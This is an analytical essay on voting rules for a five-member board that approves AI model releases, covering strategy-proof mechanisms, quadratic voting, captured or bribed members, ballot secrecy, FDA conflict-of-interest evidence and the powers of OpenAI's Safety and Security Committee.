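The board of five should vote on the findings first, and each finding should need four votes. The charter should state which options are ruled out when a finding fails. If fewer than four members find that the model stays within its authority, the board refuses approval, because a model that exceeds its authority endangers every customer. If the board fails only to find that the safeguards resist misuse by the public, it can still consider a limited release to vetted firms.

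Members then answer two questions in writing, at the same time:

1. What is the widest release you would accept rather than refuse: none, limited or full?
2. If enough members accept both kinds of release, which do you prefer?

A member who accepts a full release counts as accepting a limited one. If neither release has four acceptances, the board refuses. If only the limited release has four, the board adopts it. If both have four, a majority decides between them on the second question. In the cycle above, the members would answer full, full, limited, limited and none. Four accept a limited release and two accept a full one, so the board adopts the limited release. A cycle cannot keep the board from reaching a decision, because members compare the two releases only after both have won enough support against refusal.

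Counting acceptance of a full release as acceptance of a limited one stops supporters of full release from blocking the compromise. Suppose the public-interest member and the safety researcher would reluctantly accept a full release, and the security official would accept only a limited one. All five members then count as accepting a limited release, and four accept a full one. The limited release wins the second question by three to two. If the executive and the investors' director could claim to prefer refusal to a limited release, it would have only three acceptances, and the full release would win. The rule also overrides a supporter of full release who sincerely thinks a limited release is worse than none, perhaps because it favours large firms, but she can still vote against it on the second question.

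Members can manipulate this ballot too, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. If exactly four members accept a full release and three of them prefer it, the fourth can get a limited release by pretending that she would not accept the full one. This makes the outcome more cautious, but the board should still watch for it. The written findings she filed before discussion may show that she considered the risks of a full release acceptable. Discussion is supposed to change minds, so one change doesn't prove manipulation, but the board should question a member more closely if her votes on the facts repeatedly shift towards the result she wants.

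Other signs point to whoever controls the agenda. Proposals may arrive just before an existing approval expires, when refusal would be most painful, and go only as far as the last member whose vote is needed will tolerate. The limited release on the ballot may be so badly designed that nobody could choose it. The company may offer several versions of one option, or the chair may split a finding on which she needs a particular result. The minutes should therefore record who drafted each option and finding, which amendments members offered, and why any amendment did not come to a vote.

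## Letting members show how strongly they care

The ballots described so far record which option a member prefers, but not by how much. Suppose the executive, the investors' director and the public-interest member each value a release at +2, while the safety researcher and the security official each value it at −4. Under majority rule, the board releases the model by three votes to two, although the members' values add up to −2.

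Asking members how much they care and adding up the answers would invite exaggeration, just as averaging their risk scores did earlier. On a scale from −10 to +10, every member would write −10 or +10, the total would be 30 − 20 = +10, and the board would release the model. Fixed vote weights help only when the designer knows in advance whose stakes are usually larger. To learn how much a member cares about this release, the designer has to require members to give something up when they make a strong claim.

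### Making members pay for influence

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known way to let members show how strongly they care between 1961 and 1973. Each member reports how much releasing the model is worth to them, which can be a negative amount, and the board releases it if the total is positive. A member whose report changes the outcome pays the amount the others lose from that change.

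If all members report honestly, the total is −2 and the board refuses the release. Without the security official, the total would be 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = +2 and the board would release the model. Her report leaves the other four worse off by a combined 2 units, so she pays 2. The safety researcher also pays 2, for the same reason. The three supporters pay nothing, because the board would still refuse the release if any one of them were absent.

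Lying doesn't help a member, because her report affects whether she changes the outcome but not how much she pays for changing it. The security official pays 2 to avoid a loss of 4. If she stood to lose only 1, her honest report would bring the total to +1 and the release would go ahead. She could still block it by claiming −4, but she would then pay 2 to avoid a loss of 1. This holds whatever her colleagues report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

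Two members acting together can defeat this payment rule. If both opponents report −10, the total is −14, and removing either report would still leave it at −4. Neither changes the outcome alone, so neither pays. They could do this even if their true values were only −1 each, which would make the true total +4. Any two supporters could likewise get a release without paying by reporting +10 each.

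Sharing out the 4 units among the members would create another problem, because they would have a reason to adjust their reports to increase their colleagues' payments. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) describes one solution, leaving one member out of the vote and giving her the proceeds. This rarely changes the result in a large group, but on the board of five, leaving out either opponent would raise the total to +2, and the board would release the model.

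In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that keeps the money within the group. Each member pays for the expected harm her report does to the others, rather than the actual harm, based on what everyone believes about the others' values. Her colleagues' reports don't affect her charge, so the board can share her payment among them without giving them a reason to lie.

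Suppose everyone believes that each colleague is equally likely to value the release at +2 or −4. If the security official reports +2, her four colleagues can expect a total benefit of 1. If she reports −4, the board releases the model only when all four favour it, and their expected benefit falls to 0.5. She pays the difference, 0.5. Reporting −10 would rule out a release, so she would pay 1. If her true value is −4, she expects to lose 0.75 by reporting it, made up of the 0.5 charge and a one-in-sixteen chance of losing 4 from a release. She would lose 1 by exaggerating, so she reports honestly.

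The charges work only if they match what members believe. If one member knows that each colleague favours the release with probability 80%, but the charges still assume 50%, honesty costs her 2.14 and exaggerating still costs 1. Someone would therefore have to know the members' beliefs and reset the charges before every decision. As Eguia and colleagues point out, a planner who knew that much and wanted what was best for the group could make the decision herself. The mechanism also gives less protection, because honesty is now a member's best choice only if she expects the others to be honest.

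Neither mechanism suits a safety board. Both treat willingness to pay as a measure of how much a member cares, so an investor who expects to make millions from a launch could outbid a salaried official. They also count only the members' own gains and losses, not those of hospital patients. In the example, the two members who prevent a harmful release are the ones who pay, which would discourage anyone from raising an alarm. If the money stays within the group, a public official's income would depend on how her colleagues voted on a company's product. That could break laws on bribery or conflicts of interest, and even where it is legal, few outsiders would trust the board's decisions.

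### Votes that members can save

Designers who rule out money can ration votes instead. Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) reports a laboratory test of a version in which each member has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to add wherever she likes. Members can use each bonus vote only once, so they have a reason to save them for the decisions they care about most.

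The experiment put 182 students in groups of two, three or six, which voted on two or three proposals in a row. For each proposal a computer gave each student a value between −100 and 100, and students earned money when a vote went their way. A group scored 0 if it did no better than tossing a coin whenever its members disagreed, and 100 if the side with the larger total value always won. Compared with ordinary majority voting, storable votes raised the score by an average of 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Few students followed the theory's exact strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more at stake, which was enough to produce almost exactly the predicted scores.

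Under the same theory, plain majority voting does better for a board of five. Casella and colleagues calculate that it would score 88.3, while storable votes would typically score about 86 with either two or three proposals. Storable votes can improve a lot on majority voting when there are two members, because two members who disagree always tie, but five never tie if they all vote. Storable votes also let members reach the last proposal with unequal numbers of votes left, and whoever has the most then has extra power whether or not she cares more. If members could agree in advance to spend their votes in the way best for the group, the score would be about 91 or 92, but a member with hidden aims would not keep to that agreement.

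Such a member is the main danger. Suppose the board expects three cases in a year and gives each member three bonus votes. The investors' director casts only his regular vote in the first two cases and saves his bonus votes for the release his fund needs. If his colleagues have used theirs by then, he casts four votes and they cast one each. With one ally, he wins by five votes to three against a majority of the board. The company could help him by first submitting a minor proposal that his opponents detest enough to use their bonus votes on. In Casella's version, everyone can see how many bonus votes each member has left, so the company would know when to submit the release.

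Storable votes also don't help a member who cares more than her colleagues about every case. The security official would have the same number of votes as everyone else and no unimportant cases where she could save them.

### Linking many decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) extends the idea of a budget to members' reports of their preferences. Suppose a member is equally likely to value any proposal at −2, −1, +1 or +2. If the board has 100 such proposals, she must assign each value to exactly 25 of them, and the board decides each proposal as though her reports were true. If she claims a strong preference where she has a weak one, she must claim a weak one elsewhere, so she gains nothing by swapping them.

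Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, the share on which members have to misstate their values approaches zero, and the results approach those of an honest group. Groups who collude also gain less as more decisions are linked. The mechanism doesn't require money or comparing one person's feelings with another's. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

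The result requires a large number of proposals. With 100 proposals, a member would have to misreport her values on about 7 of them, on average, to meet the quota. With four, she would have to misreport on an average of 1.27, or nearly a third, and could be completely honest only 9% of the time. If all four models in a year were dangerous, the quota would force the security official to declare strong support for one of them.

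The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent copies of one problem, that the designer knows how often each member will hold each value, and that one member's information would not change another's mind. A board that reviews a coding tool in March and a biology model in June can't meet the first two conditions. If its members have seen different test results, it doesn't meet the last one either.

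### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets a member buy multiple votes on a question, but x votes cost x². One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the price of each further vote rises steadily. She keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. A vote's worth is the value she places on the outcome multiplied by the chance that one more vote will change it. If that chance is the same for everyone, members buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the opening example, each supporter might buy one vote and each opponent two, and the board would refuse the release by four votes to three.

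Lalley and Weyl (2014) note in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price has this property. They also show that voters don't all have quite the same chance of changing the outcome, so quadratic voting reliably picks the option with the greater total value only as the group becomes large. Eguia and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two options, but warn that it may fail when the group is small, preferences are correlated or members collude, and all three could apply to a board of five.

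A fixed budget of credits removes the influence of wealth. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider this the most practical version of quadratic voting in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*. But members can't use the credits for anything else, so in a single yes-or-no vote they would all spend their whole budgets, and the result would match majority rule. Credits show how much members care only if a budget has to cover several decisions, which also lets members save credits for later votes.

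Suppose each member receives one credit per case. Four members spend theirs evenly, while the investors' director saves all of his for one release. The table compares this with a budget of one storable vote per case.

| Budget | Cases needed before he and one ally outvote the other three | Cases needed before he outvotes all four alone |
|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | 3 | 5 |
| Credits with a quadratic price | 5 | 17 |

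The quadratic price makes saving less effective but doesn't prevent it. It also gives members a reason to trade votes. Suppose the executive and the investors' director each have 18 credits and care about different releases. Acting alone, each can buy four votes on his own release, with two credits left over. If each instead buys three votes on each release, both releases get six votes for the same 18 credits per member.

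Eguia and colleagues report that Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used credits in a quadratic scheme to divide $40 million among competing proposals. This purpose suits credits better because the legislators could compare many proposals at once and didn't have to guess what would come up later.

### When members differ in what they know

If members share an aim, the strength of their votes should reflect the strength of their evidence. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) finds that quadratic voting can then do worse than linear pricing, under which every vote costs the same, because rising prices discourage well-informed members from using what they know.

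In their two-voter model, suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a novice 65%. A correct decision is worth 10 to each of them, and a tie counts as a wrong decision. If the novice has bought one vote, the expert needs two to overrule him. Overruling him raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to her. Two votes cost 2 at a linear price, so she buys them. At a quadratic price they cost 4, so she leaves the decision to the novice. The expert could still decide alone if both expected her to, but quadratic voting adds a second stable outcome in which the novice decides.

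The example depends on how the board breaks ties. If it tossed a coin, the expert could buy one vote for 1, force a tie whenever they disagreed, and gain 1.25. The paper's appendix claims that the result still holds with a coin toss, but the proof leaves out the option of buying one vote. Linear prices don't always help either. With three equally accurate voters, Benhaim and colleagues find that neither price improves on one person, one vote. More generally, *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* concludes that the best rule depends on how stakes and information are spread among the voters.

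Members who share an aim may not need prices. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) describes a rule that lets each member cast any fraction of one vote. Suppose two members are moderately reliable, and a third is sometimes certain and otherwise only as reliable as they are. If members cast 0.4 of a vote when unsure and a whole vote when certain, the third member decides when she is certain, and the majority decides otherwise. The group then does as well as if its members had pooled everything they knew. But this works only if they share an aim, because a member with a different aim would always claim to be certain.

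### Strategy-proof voting issue by issue

Another approach is to stop asking about intensity and remove the reasons to lie. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine many people's preferences about an AI system's behaviour. They divide the problem into separate questions with two possible answers each, and settle each question by a vote. The voting rule can vary, but an extra vote for an answer must never count against it, and a unanimous vote must always win. They prove that every such rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by voting dishonestly. A threshold of three, four or five approvals out of five meets both conditions, and different questions can have different thresholds.

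The proof assumes that a person's total benefit is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the system's answers, so the benefit from one answer doesn't depend on the others. It also assumes that nobody is indifferent on any question. The first assumption fails when a release requires two findings to pass, which is why the member in the earlier example could gain by falsely denying one of them. It is more plausible for separate conditions on a release, such as how long the company keeps usage records and whether it must publish a summary of its tests. But if strict record-keeping would make a member less worried about wide access, those two questions aren't separate, and she may again have a reason to lie.

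Ignoring how strongly members care can reduce the total benefit of a decision. One rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues study picks a person at random and follows her wishes. They show that when a few people strongly oppose what a large majority mildly wants, the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total benefit. They did not find this pattern in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas, where the rule lost only a limited share of the benefit. The pattern is more likely on an approval board, because designers often add a seat specifically for people who might suffer a severe loss.

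### When a plain threshold is better

A plain majority vote is hard to improve on for a single yes-or-no decision without payments. In 2012 Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger studied groups whose members don't yet know which option they will prefer or how strongly. If neither option has an advantage in advance and members' values are independent, majority rule gives the highest expected total benefit of any rule that treats members alike and gives them no reason to lie. When values are correlated, another rule is sometimes better for everyone.

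On a safety board, opponents of a release usually stand to lose more than its supporters stand to gain. In the opening example, an unwanted approval is twice as bad as an unwanted refusal, so the earlier formula for unequal harms gives a threshold of four approvals. The board then refuses the release without asking members how strongly they feel. The threshold will still be wrong in unusual cases. For example, if three members would each gain 6 and two would each lose 1, the board would refuse a release with a total value of +16. But members can't change the threshold by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

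Alex Gershkov, Benny Moldovanu and Xianwen Shi extended this approach in 2017 to several options on one scale. They found that, among strategy-proof rules that use neither money nor chance, the best one for total benefit is in effect a series of votes. Each vote's threshold depends on how much members on either side typically gain or lose. Suppose a limited release usually harms its opponents twice as much as a refusal harms its supporters, and going from limited to full release usually harms opponents of that step five times as much as stopping at limited release harms its supporters. The board of five would then require four approvals for the limited release and all five for the full one. Members must again agree on a rough figure for typical stakes, and their preferences must fit the scale.

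A plain threshold is therefore better for releases when a board decides only a few cases a year, the cases are unlike one another, or a member may be serving an outside interest. Credits are more useful for small choices the board makes all at once, such as which of thirty proposed tests the company should run first. Members can see the whole list before they spend any credits, and no single test is likely to be worth much to an outsider. If one is, perhaps because it would expose a fault the company wants to hide, the board should take it off the list and require it by an ordinary vote.

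## Protecting decisions from captured or dishonest members

An investors' director who plans to sell his fund's stake next month may vote for the release regardless of the test results. A designer who doesn't know which member an outsider has captured can't exclude that member, but can set a voting threshold that limits what a captured member can do.

Suppose that up to f of the n members vote as an outside interest wishes, and a release needs k approvals. Captured members can approve a release alone if there are at least k of them, so k must be greater than f. They can block one alone if the n − f honest members are too few to reach the threshold, so k must be at most n − f. The two conditions together are

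f < k ≤ n − f.

If one member of the board of five is captured, requiring two, three or four approvals prevents that member from approving or blocking a proposal alone. If two are captured, only a threshold of three prevents them from doing either by themselves. If three are captured, no threshold can prevent both, because they are the majority.

A veto held by one member fails the second condition whatever the threshold, because an outsider who wants to stop a release, such as a rival developer, needs to capture only that member. If the other four members can override the veto, but only if all four agree, the outsider has to capture one of them as well.

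The number of captured members can also differ between the two conditions. The executive and the investors' director both gain from a launch, so a designer might fear two improper approvals but only one improper refusal. Then k must be more than two and at most four, so the board could require either three or four approvals.

### Why some computer systems need more members

Networks of computers that must agree even if some are faulty or hacked can often do so only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty or hacked. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that this limit applies when the computers exchange private messages that they can't authenticate.

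Suppose a five-member board requires three approvals, and members send their votes to one another privately. The executive approves, the safety researcher and the security official refuse, and an outsider has captured the other two members. Those two tell the executive that they approve, but tell the researcher and the official that they refuse. As a result, the executive counts three approvals, while the researcher and the official each count one. Comparing the votes they received doesn't reliably resolve the discrepancy, because the captured members can also lie about what others told them.

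Digital signatures expose such lies if every message arrives on time, but many networks can't guarantee that. A machine that can't distinguish faulty machines from slow ones has to act after receiving messages from n − f of the n machines, where f is the number that may be faulty. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members could be faulty, the two groups might reach opposite decisions. Preventing this requires n − 2f to be greater than f, so n must again be greater than 3f, which means a system needs at least seven machines to withstand two faulty ones.

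A board can protect its decisions from captured or dishonest members by keeping one authenticated public count. Each member votes once, and a missing vote counts as a refusal. Every member should see the same record, because a dishonest secretary who alone received the votes could decide the result without capturing anyone. With these rules, a board of five can withstand two captured members.

### Capture combined with honest mistakes

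Captured members who can't decide alone may still get their way if just a few honest members make mistakes. Suppose, as before, that each honest member independently approves 80% of good releases and 25% of bad ones. On a five-member board that requires four approvals, only three of the other four members need to approve if the fifth always approves, but all four must if the fifth always refuses.

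| Rule | Releases | All five honest | One always approves | One always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Good approved | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% |
| 3 of 5 | Bad approved | 10.4% | 26.2% | 5.1% |
| 4 of 5 | Good approved | 73.7% | 81.9% | 41.0% |
| 4 of 5 | Bad approved | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |

When κ is 2, a member who always approves raises the loss to 0.55 under a threshold of three, but leaves it at 0.28 under a threshold of four. With a member who always refuses, the loss is 0.28 under a threshold of three and 0.60 under a threshold of four. If one member is captured, requiring four approvals is therefore better when the chance that she favours release is above about 54%. It often will be, because the company usually has more money at stake in a release than anyone has in stopping it.

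If two captured members always approve, a threshold of three approvals still meets both conditions. But a bad release then needs only one mistaken approval from an honest member, and the board approves 58% of bad releases.

Adding honest members helps limit the effect of a captured or dishonest one. On a board of seven that requires five approvals, one member who always approves raises the share of bad releases approved from 1.3% to 3.8%, and one who always refuses lowers the share of good releases approved from 85% to 66%. But a larger board also gives an outsider more members to try to influence, and these figures assume that the new members' errors are independent.

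An outsider may need a captured member's vote only once. If she votes honestly on every other release, her record will look normal.

### Buying a committee

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a board can cost almost nothing, even though there are more people to pay than with a single official. Suppose the board of five needs three approvals, every member knows that the model is dangerous, and each would count its release as a $1 million loss to herself. The company offers each member $100 to vote yes, plus another $1 million if her vote turns out to be pivotal.

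A company could bribe five board members by promising each of them $100 for a yes vote, plus compensation for her loss if her vote changes the result. Each member is then $100 better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All five approve, so no single vote changes the result and the company pays only $500. It would have had to pay a single official more than $1 million.

The scheme works for any threshold below unanimity. If the board needs three approvals, the company can leave one member out, and the four-to-one result will look like ordinary disagreement. If approval must be unanimous, every vote is pivotal when all five members approve, so the company would have to pay $5 million. Unanimity therefore makes approval expensive to buy, but it also lets an outsider block a release by capturing any one member. Members can't protect the board by promising each other beforehand to refuse,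 because each still gains by breaking the promise.

Bribery costs more if the company can only pay members for voting yes, regardless of how others vote. It then has to compensate three members in full, for $3 million. Members also have to trust the company to pay, since no court would enforce the deal. Dal Bó argues that a long-lived company can earn a reputation for paying. He also assumes that no rival is bidding for the same votes. The model shows that such bribes are possible, but not how often anyone offers them.

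One of his remedies is to let members switch to unanimity by secret ballot after the company has made its offers. If any two of the five could make the switch, the company would have to pay four members full compensation, $4 million in total, to prevent it. For honest members, this rule has the same effect as requiring four approvals from the start. But if the board required four approvals in an open vote, the company could still buy the result for $500.

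### Secret or open ballots

A secret ballot prevents the company from rewarding pivotal votes, as long as the company learns only whether the release passed. An open ballot lets the public punish members who vote badly. Dal Bó compares these effects by supposing that members value their seats. After a bad release, the public removes only those who voted for it if the ballot was open, and everyone if it was secret. Suppose the board of five needs three approvals and a bad release again costs each member $1 million. His reasoning then gives the following prices for the company.

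| Value of a seat to each member | Price with open votes | Price with secret votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost nothing | $3 million |
| $100,000 | $0.4 million | $3.3 million |
| $1 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| $5 million | $18 million | $18 million |

In this model, open voting never makes the board more expensive to buy than secret voting does. When members value their seats highly, however, open voting makes the board no cheaper to buy and lets the public keep honest members. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless members face strong pressure from a public that can recognise a bad vote. A release board may not have such a public when it votes, since much of the evidence is confidential.

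Secrecy is hard to keep on a small board. Announcing that a decision was unanimous reveals every member's vote. An outsider can also reward a group without knowing how individuals voted. *Pivotal Patronage*, by Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, shows this for parties that promise benefits to whichever precinct supports them most. A board that wants secret ballots should therefore announce only the decision, never the vote count, and give members no way to prove how they voted.

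Secret ballots also affect honest members who care about their careers. *Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) finds that when the public can't see individual votes, it judges each member by the group's decision, and members lean towards the outcome that the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often. A board that requires four approvals might therefore refuse more releases under a secret ballot than its designer intended. Levy also finds that secrecy can still lead to better decisions than openness if the designer chooses a voting rule that suits it.

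Openness also has drawbacks. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled committee members who want to appear competent and tested the model's predictions in a laboratory. Greater transparency made groups worse at combining what their members knew, in both discussion and voting.

When Dal Bó wrote, the European Central Bank kept its monetary policy committee's votes on interest rates secret, while the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve made theirs public. He thinks secrecy suits the European bank because governments might put pressure on members from their own countries. But this difference between the banks doesn't show whether secret or public voting leads to better decisions.

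The Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how publishing discussions affects them. In 1993 its interest-rate committee, whose votes were already public, agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more. Both studies compare the years before and after 1993, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

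The board of five should probably publish votes and written reasons but keep its discussions confidential. After arguing about a release for days, members will usually know how each of them voted, so a secret ballot offers little protection if any of them talks. A secret ballot makes more sense when members face threats, or when the charter can't stop the company from paying them later.

### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

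*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) compared the votes of FDA advisers with their declared ties to drug companies, using transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. The analysis of individual votes could include only meetings where advisers disagreed and at least one had a relevant tie.

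| Tie | Usable meetings | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to advisers without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39–1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12–1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03–1.17 |

Oddly, advisers with ties to a competitor favoured the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people who work with industry may be friendlier to it in general, and warn that 11 meetings are too few to detect an effect of ties to the drug's maker. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result.

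Financial ties could have affected the outcome of one meeting outside the study's sample. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers that might harm the heart. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the votes of those who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

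*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Compared with advisers who had no ties, those with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who sat on advisory boards only for the maker had 4.97 times the odds. If an adviser without ties would favour a drug 60% of the time, these ratios imply 69% and 88%. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors didn't differ clearly from those with none.

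These studies don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since a company may recruit advisers who already like its drug. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found no consistent link between members' financial ties and their votes. The link was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties.

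A moderately biased member does less harm on a board than a captured one. Suppose a board has five members and needs four votes to approve a release. One member's odds of approving a bad release are raised as much as the odds of favouring a drug were for the FDA advisers in Pham-Kanter's study. The share of bad releases that the board approves then rises from 1.6% to 1.9% if the member has an ordinary tie to the company, and to 3.3% if the member sits on the company's advisory board. A member who always approves raises it to 5.1%. But the FDA's advisers could only recommend, and a company has more reason to influence a board whose approval it needs.

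A release board should check its public-interest member for conflicts of interest too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings held from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes. They found that about 2% of the space on the FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships, under the heading "Other Involvements". A release board should use its own form to ask members directly who funds any organisation they help to run.

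### Choosing and replacing members

When setting f, designers should count sources of influence, not just people. If one minister appoints three members and can dismiss them, a company that wins over the minister may gain all three votes. Directors who sit on two boards that are meant to check each other, as at OpenAI, also weaken the check, and a panel of AI models from one developer may share any bias the developer built in.

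A voting threshold cannot protect a committee from someone who can replace all its members. In 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines over alleged conflicts of interest, and replaced them with his own appointees (RAPS, 2025). Yet members' reported conflicts had fallen from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*.

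Having different parties appoint members limits the danger from captured or dishonest members. If a five-member board requires four approvals, no party should appoint more than one member, because two could block every release. If it requires three, a party could appoint two without controlling the result. But each party may choose someone loyal over someone knowledgeable, and members may then bargain for their appointers instead of judging the evidence.

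Fixed terms help if the appointer can't dismiss a member early. With five-year terms that end in different years, a new appointer who filled every vacancy would still need three years to choose a majority. Making the terms non-renewable also removes the temptation to vote in ways that would win reappointment. But the board then loses experienced people, and an AI security expert's knowledge may be out of date before her term ends. A departing member may also hope for a job at the company, so the charter should bar her from taking its money for some years after she leaves.

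Recusal, where a member with a conflict of interest stands aside, can deprive a board of expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) studied a law that in effect excluded FDA advisers with financial ties. The committees' average expertise fell sharply, and the remaining advisers voted for approval more often, the opposite of what critics of industry would expect. The FDA also found it harder to recruit advisers after tightening its rules, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. A board can keep some of the expertise by letting a recused member answer her colleagues' questions, with her conflict on record, and then leave before they deliberate and vote.

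Recusal can distort decisions on a small board. If one of five members steps aside and a release still needs four approvals, the remaining four must be unanimous. They then approve only 41% of good releases, the same as if she had stayed and always refused. If the threshold falls to three, they approve 5.1% of bad releases, the same as if she had stayed and always approved. The charter should therefore name a substitute for each seat in advance.

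Members also need to know why a colleague stepped aside. CSPI (2024), a consumer group, notes that the FDA generally doesn't publish the reasons for recusals. Without those reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a recusal removed a biased member or an inconvenient one. Another member or an outside ethics officer should rule on disputed conflicts of interest, because a chair with sole power to exclude members could use it to choose the result.

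Random selection makes members harder to buy in advance. Suppose the board draws five members from a pool of fifteen shortly before each vote, and a release needs three approvals. With a permanent board, an outsider has to capture three people to control the decision. If she captures three people in the pool, there is only a 2% chance that all three will be drawn, and she needs to capture eight for a better-than-even chance of a majority. But with three captured members in the pool, there is still a 74% chance that at least one will be on the board, so the number of approvals required matters as much as before.

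It is hard to find fifteen people who understand advanced AI, have security clearance and don't depend on the industry for income. A simple lottery might also leave out the only expert on cyberattacks, or everyone who speaks for the public. Drawing the member for each seat from a separate short list would prevent that, but it would give whoever compiles the lists some of the power to choose members.

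Publishing members' reasons keeps more expertise on the board than recusal or random selection does, but it can reveal attack methods and encourage members to write for an audience. The board can withhold dangerous details from the public and let an auditor with clearance read the full text. A captured member will find it hard to apply the same standard to every model, so the auditor should compare each member's reasons across releases, especially where a member excuses a fault she earlier treated as decisive.

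## Judging existing bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Axon

The questions a designer asks about a new board also apply to an existing one. An outsider can ask which decisions need the board's consent, what happens if it doesn't decide, how many votes it needs and whether anyone holds a veto. It matters just as much who appoints its members, where they get their information, and who can overrule or abolish the board. AI companies have published answers to only some of these questions. OpenAI has published more than most about its Safety and Security Committee, but not its voting rule.

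### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety (OpenAI, 2024). The first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he helped advise the board on his own company's safety decisions. He had left by September, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as independent. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could now delay a release, but it shared this authority with the full board, and OpenAI didn't explain whether the committee could use it alone.

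The committee's present powers come from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company. The two attorneys general supervise the nonprofit and agreed not to object to the change in return for the commitments. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also demand safeguards, and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching power to halt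 releases.

The memorandum also bars the committee and the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. They may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This removes one source of conflict, because nobody on the committee can properly argue that a delay would lower the company's value. But members who follow the mission faithfully can still have very different values of κ.

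On paper, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. But the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", and it leaves the details of the approval right to a contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI hadn't published that contract by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee must approve a risky internal test, a new training run or a military contract.

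### Who decides first, and what happens if the committee does nothing

Before a model reaches the committee, it passes through OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The committee then oversees those decisions. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

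A model is held back by default if the committee has a right of approval, but released by default if the committee has only a power to halt. The memorandum grants both powers, but says the approval right is to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring. Under the framework, that practice was for the committee to oversee decisions that the leadership made. Kolter's description also sounds more like a power to object. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

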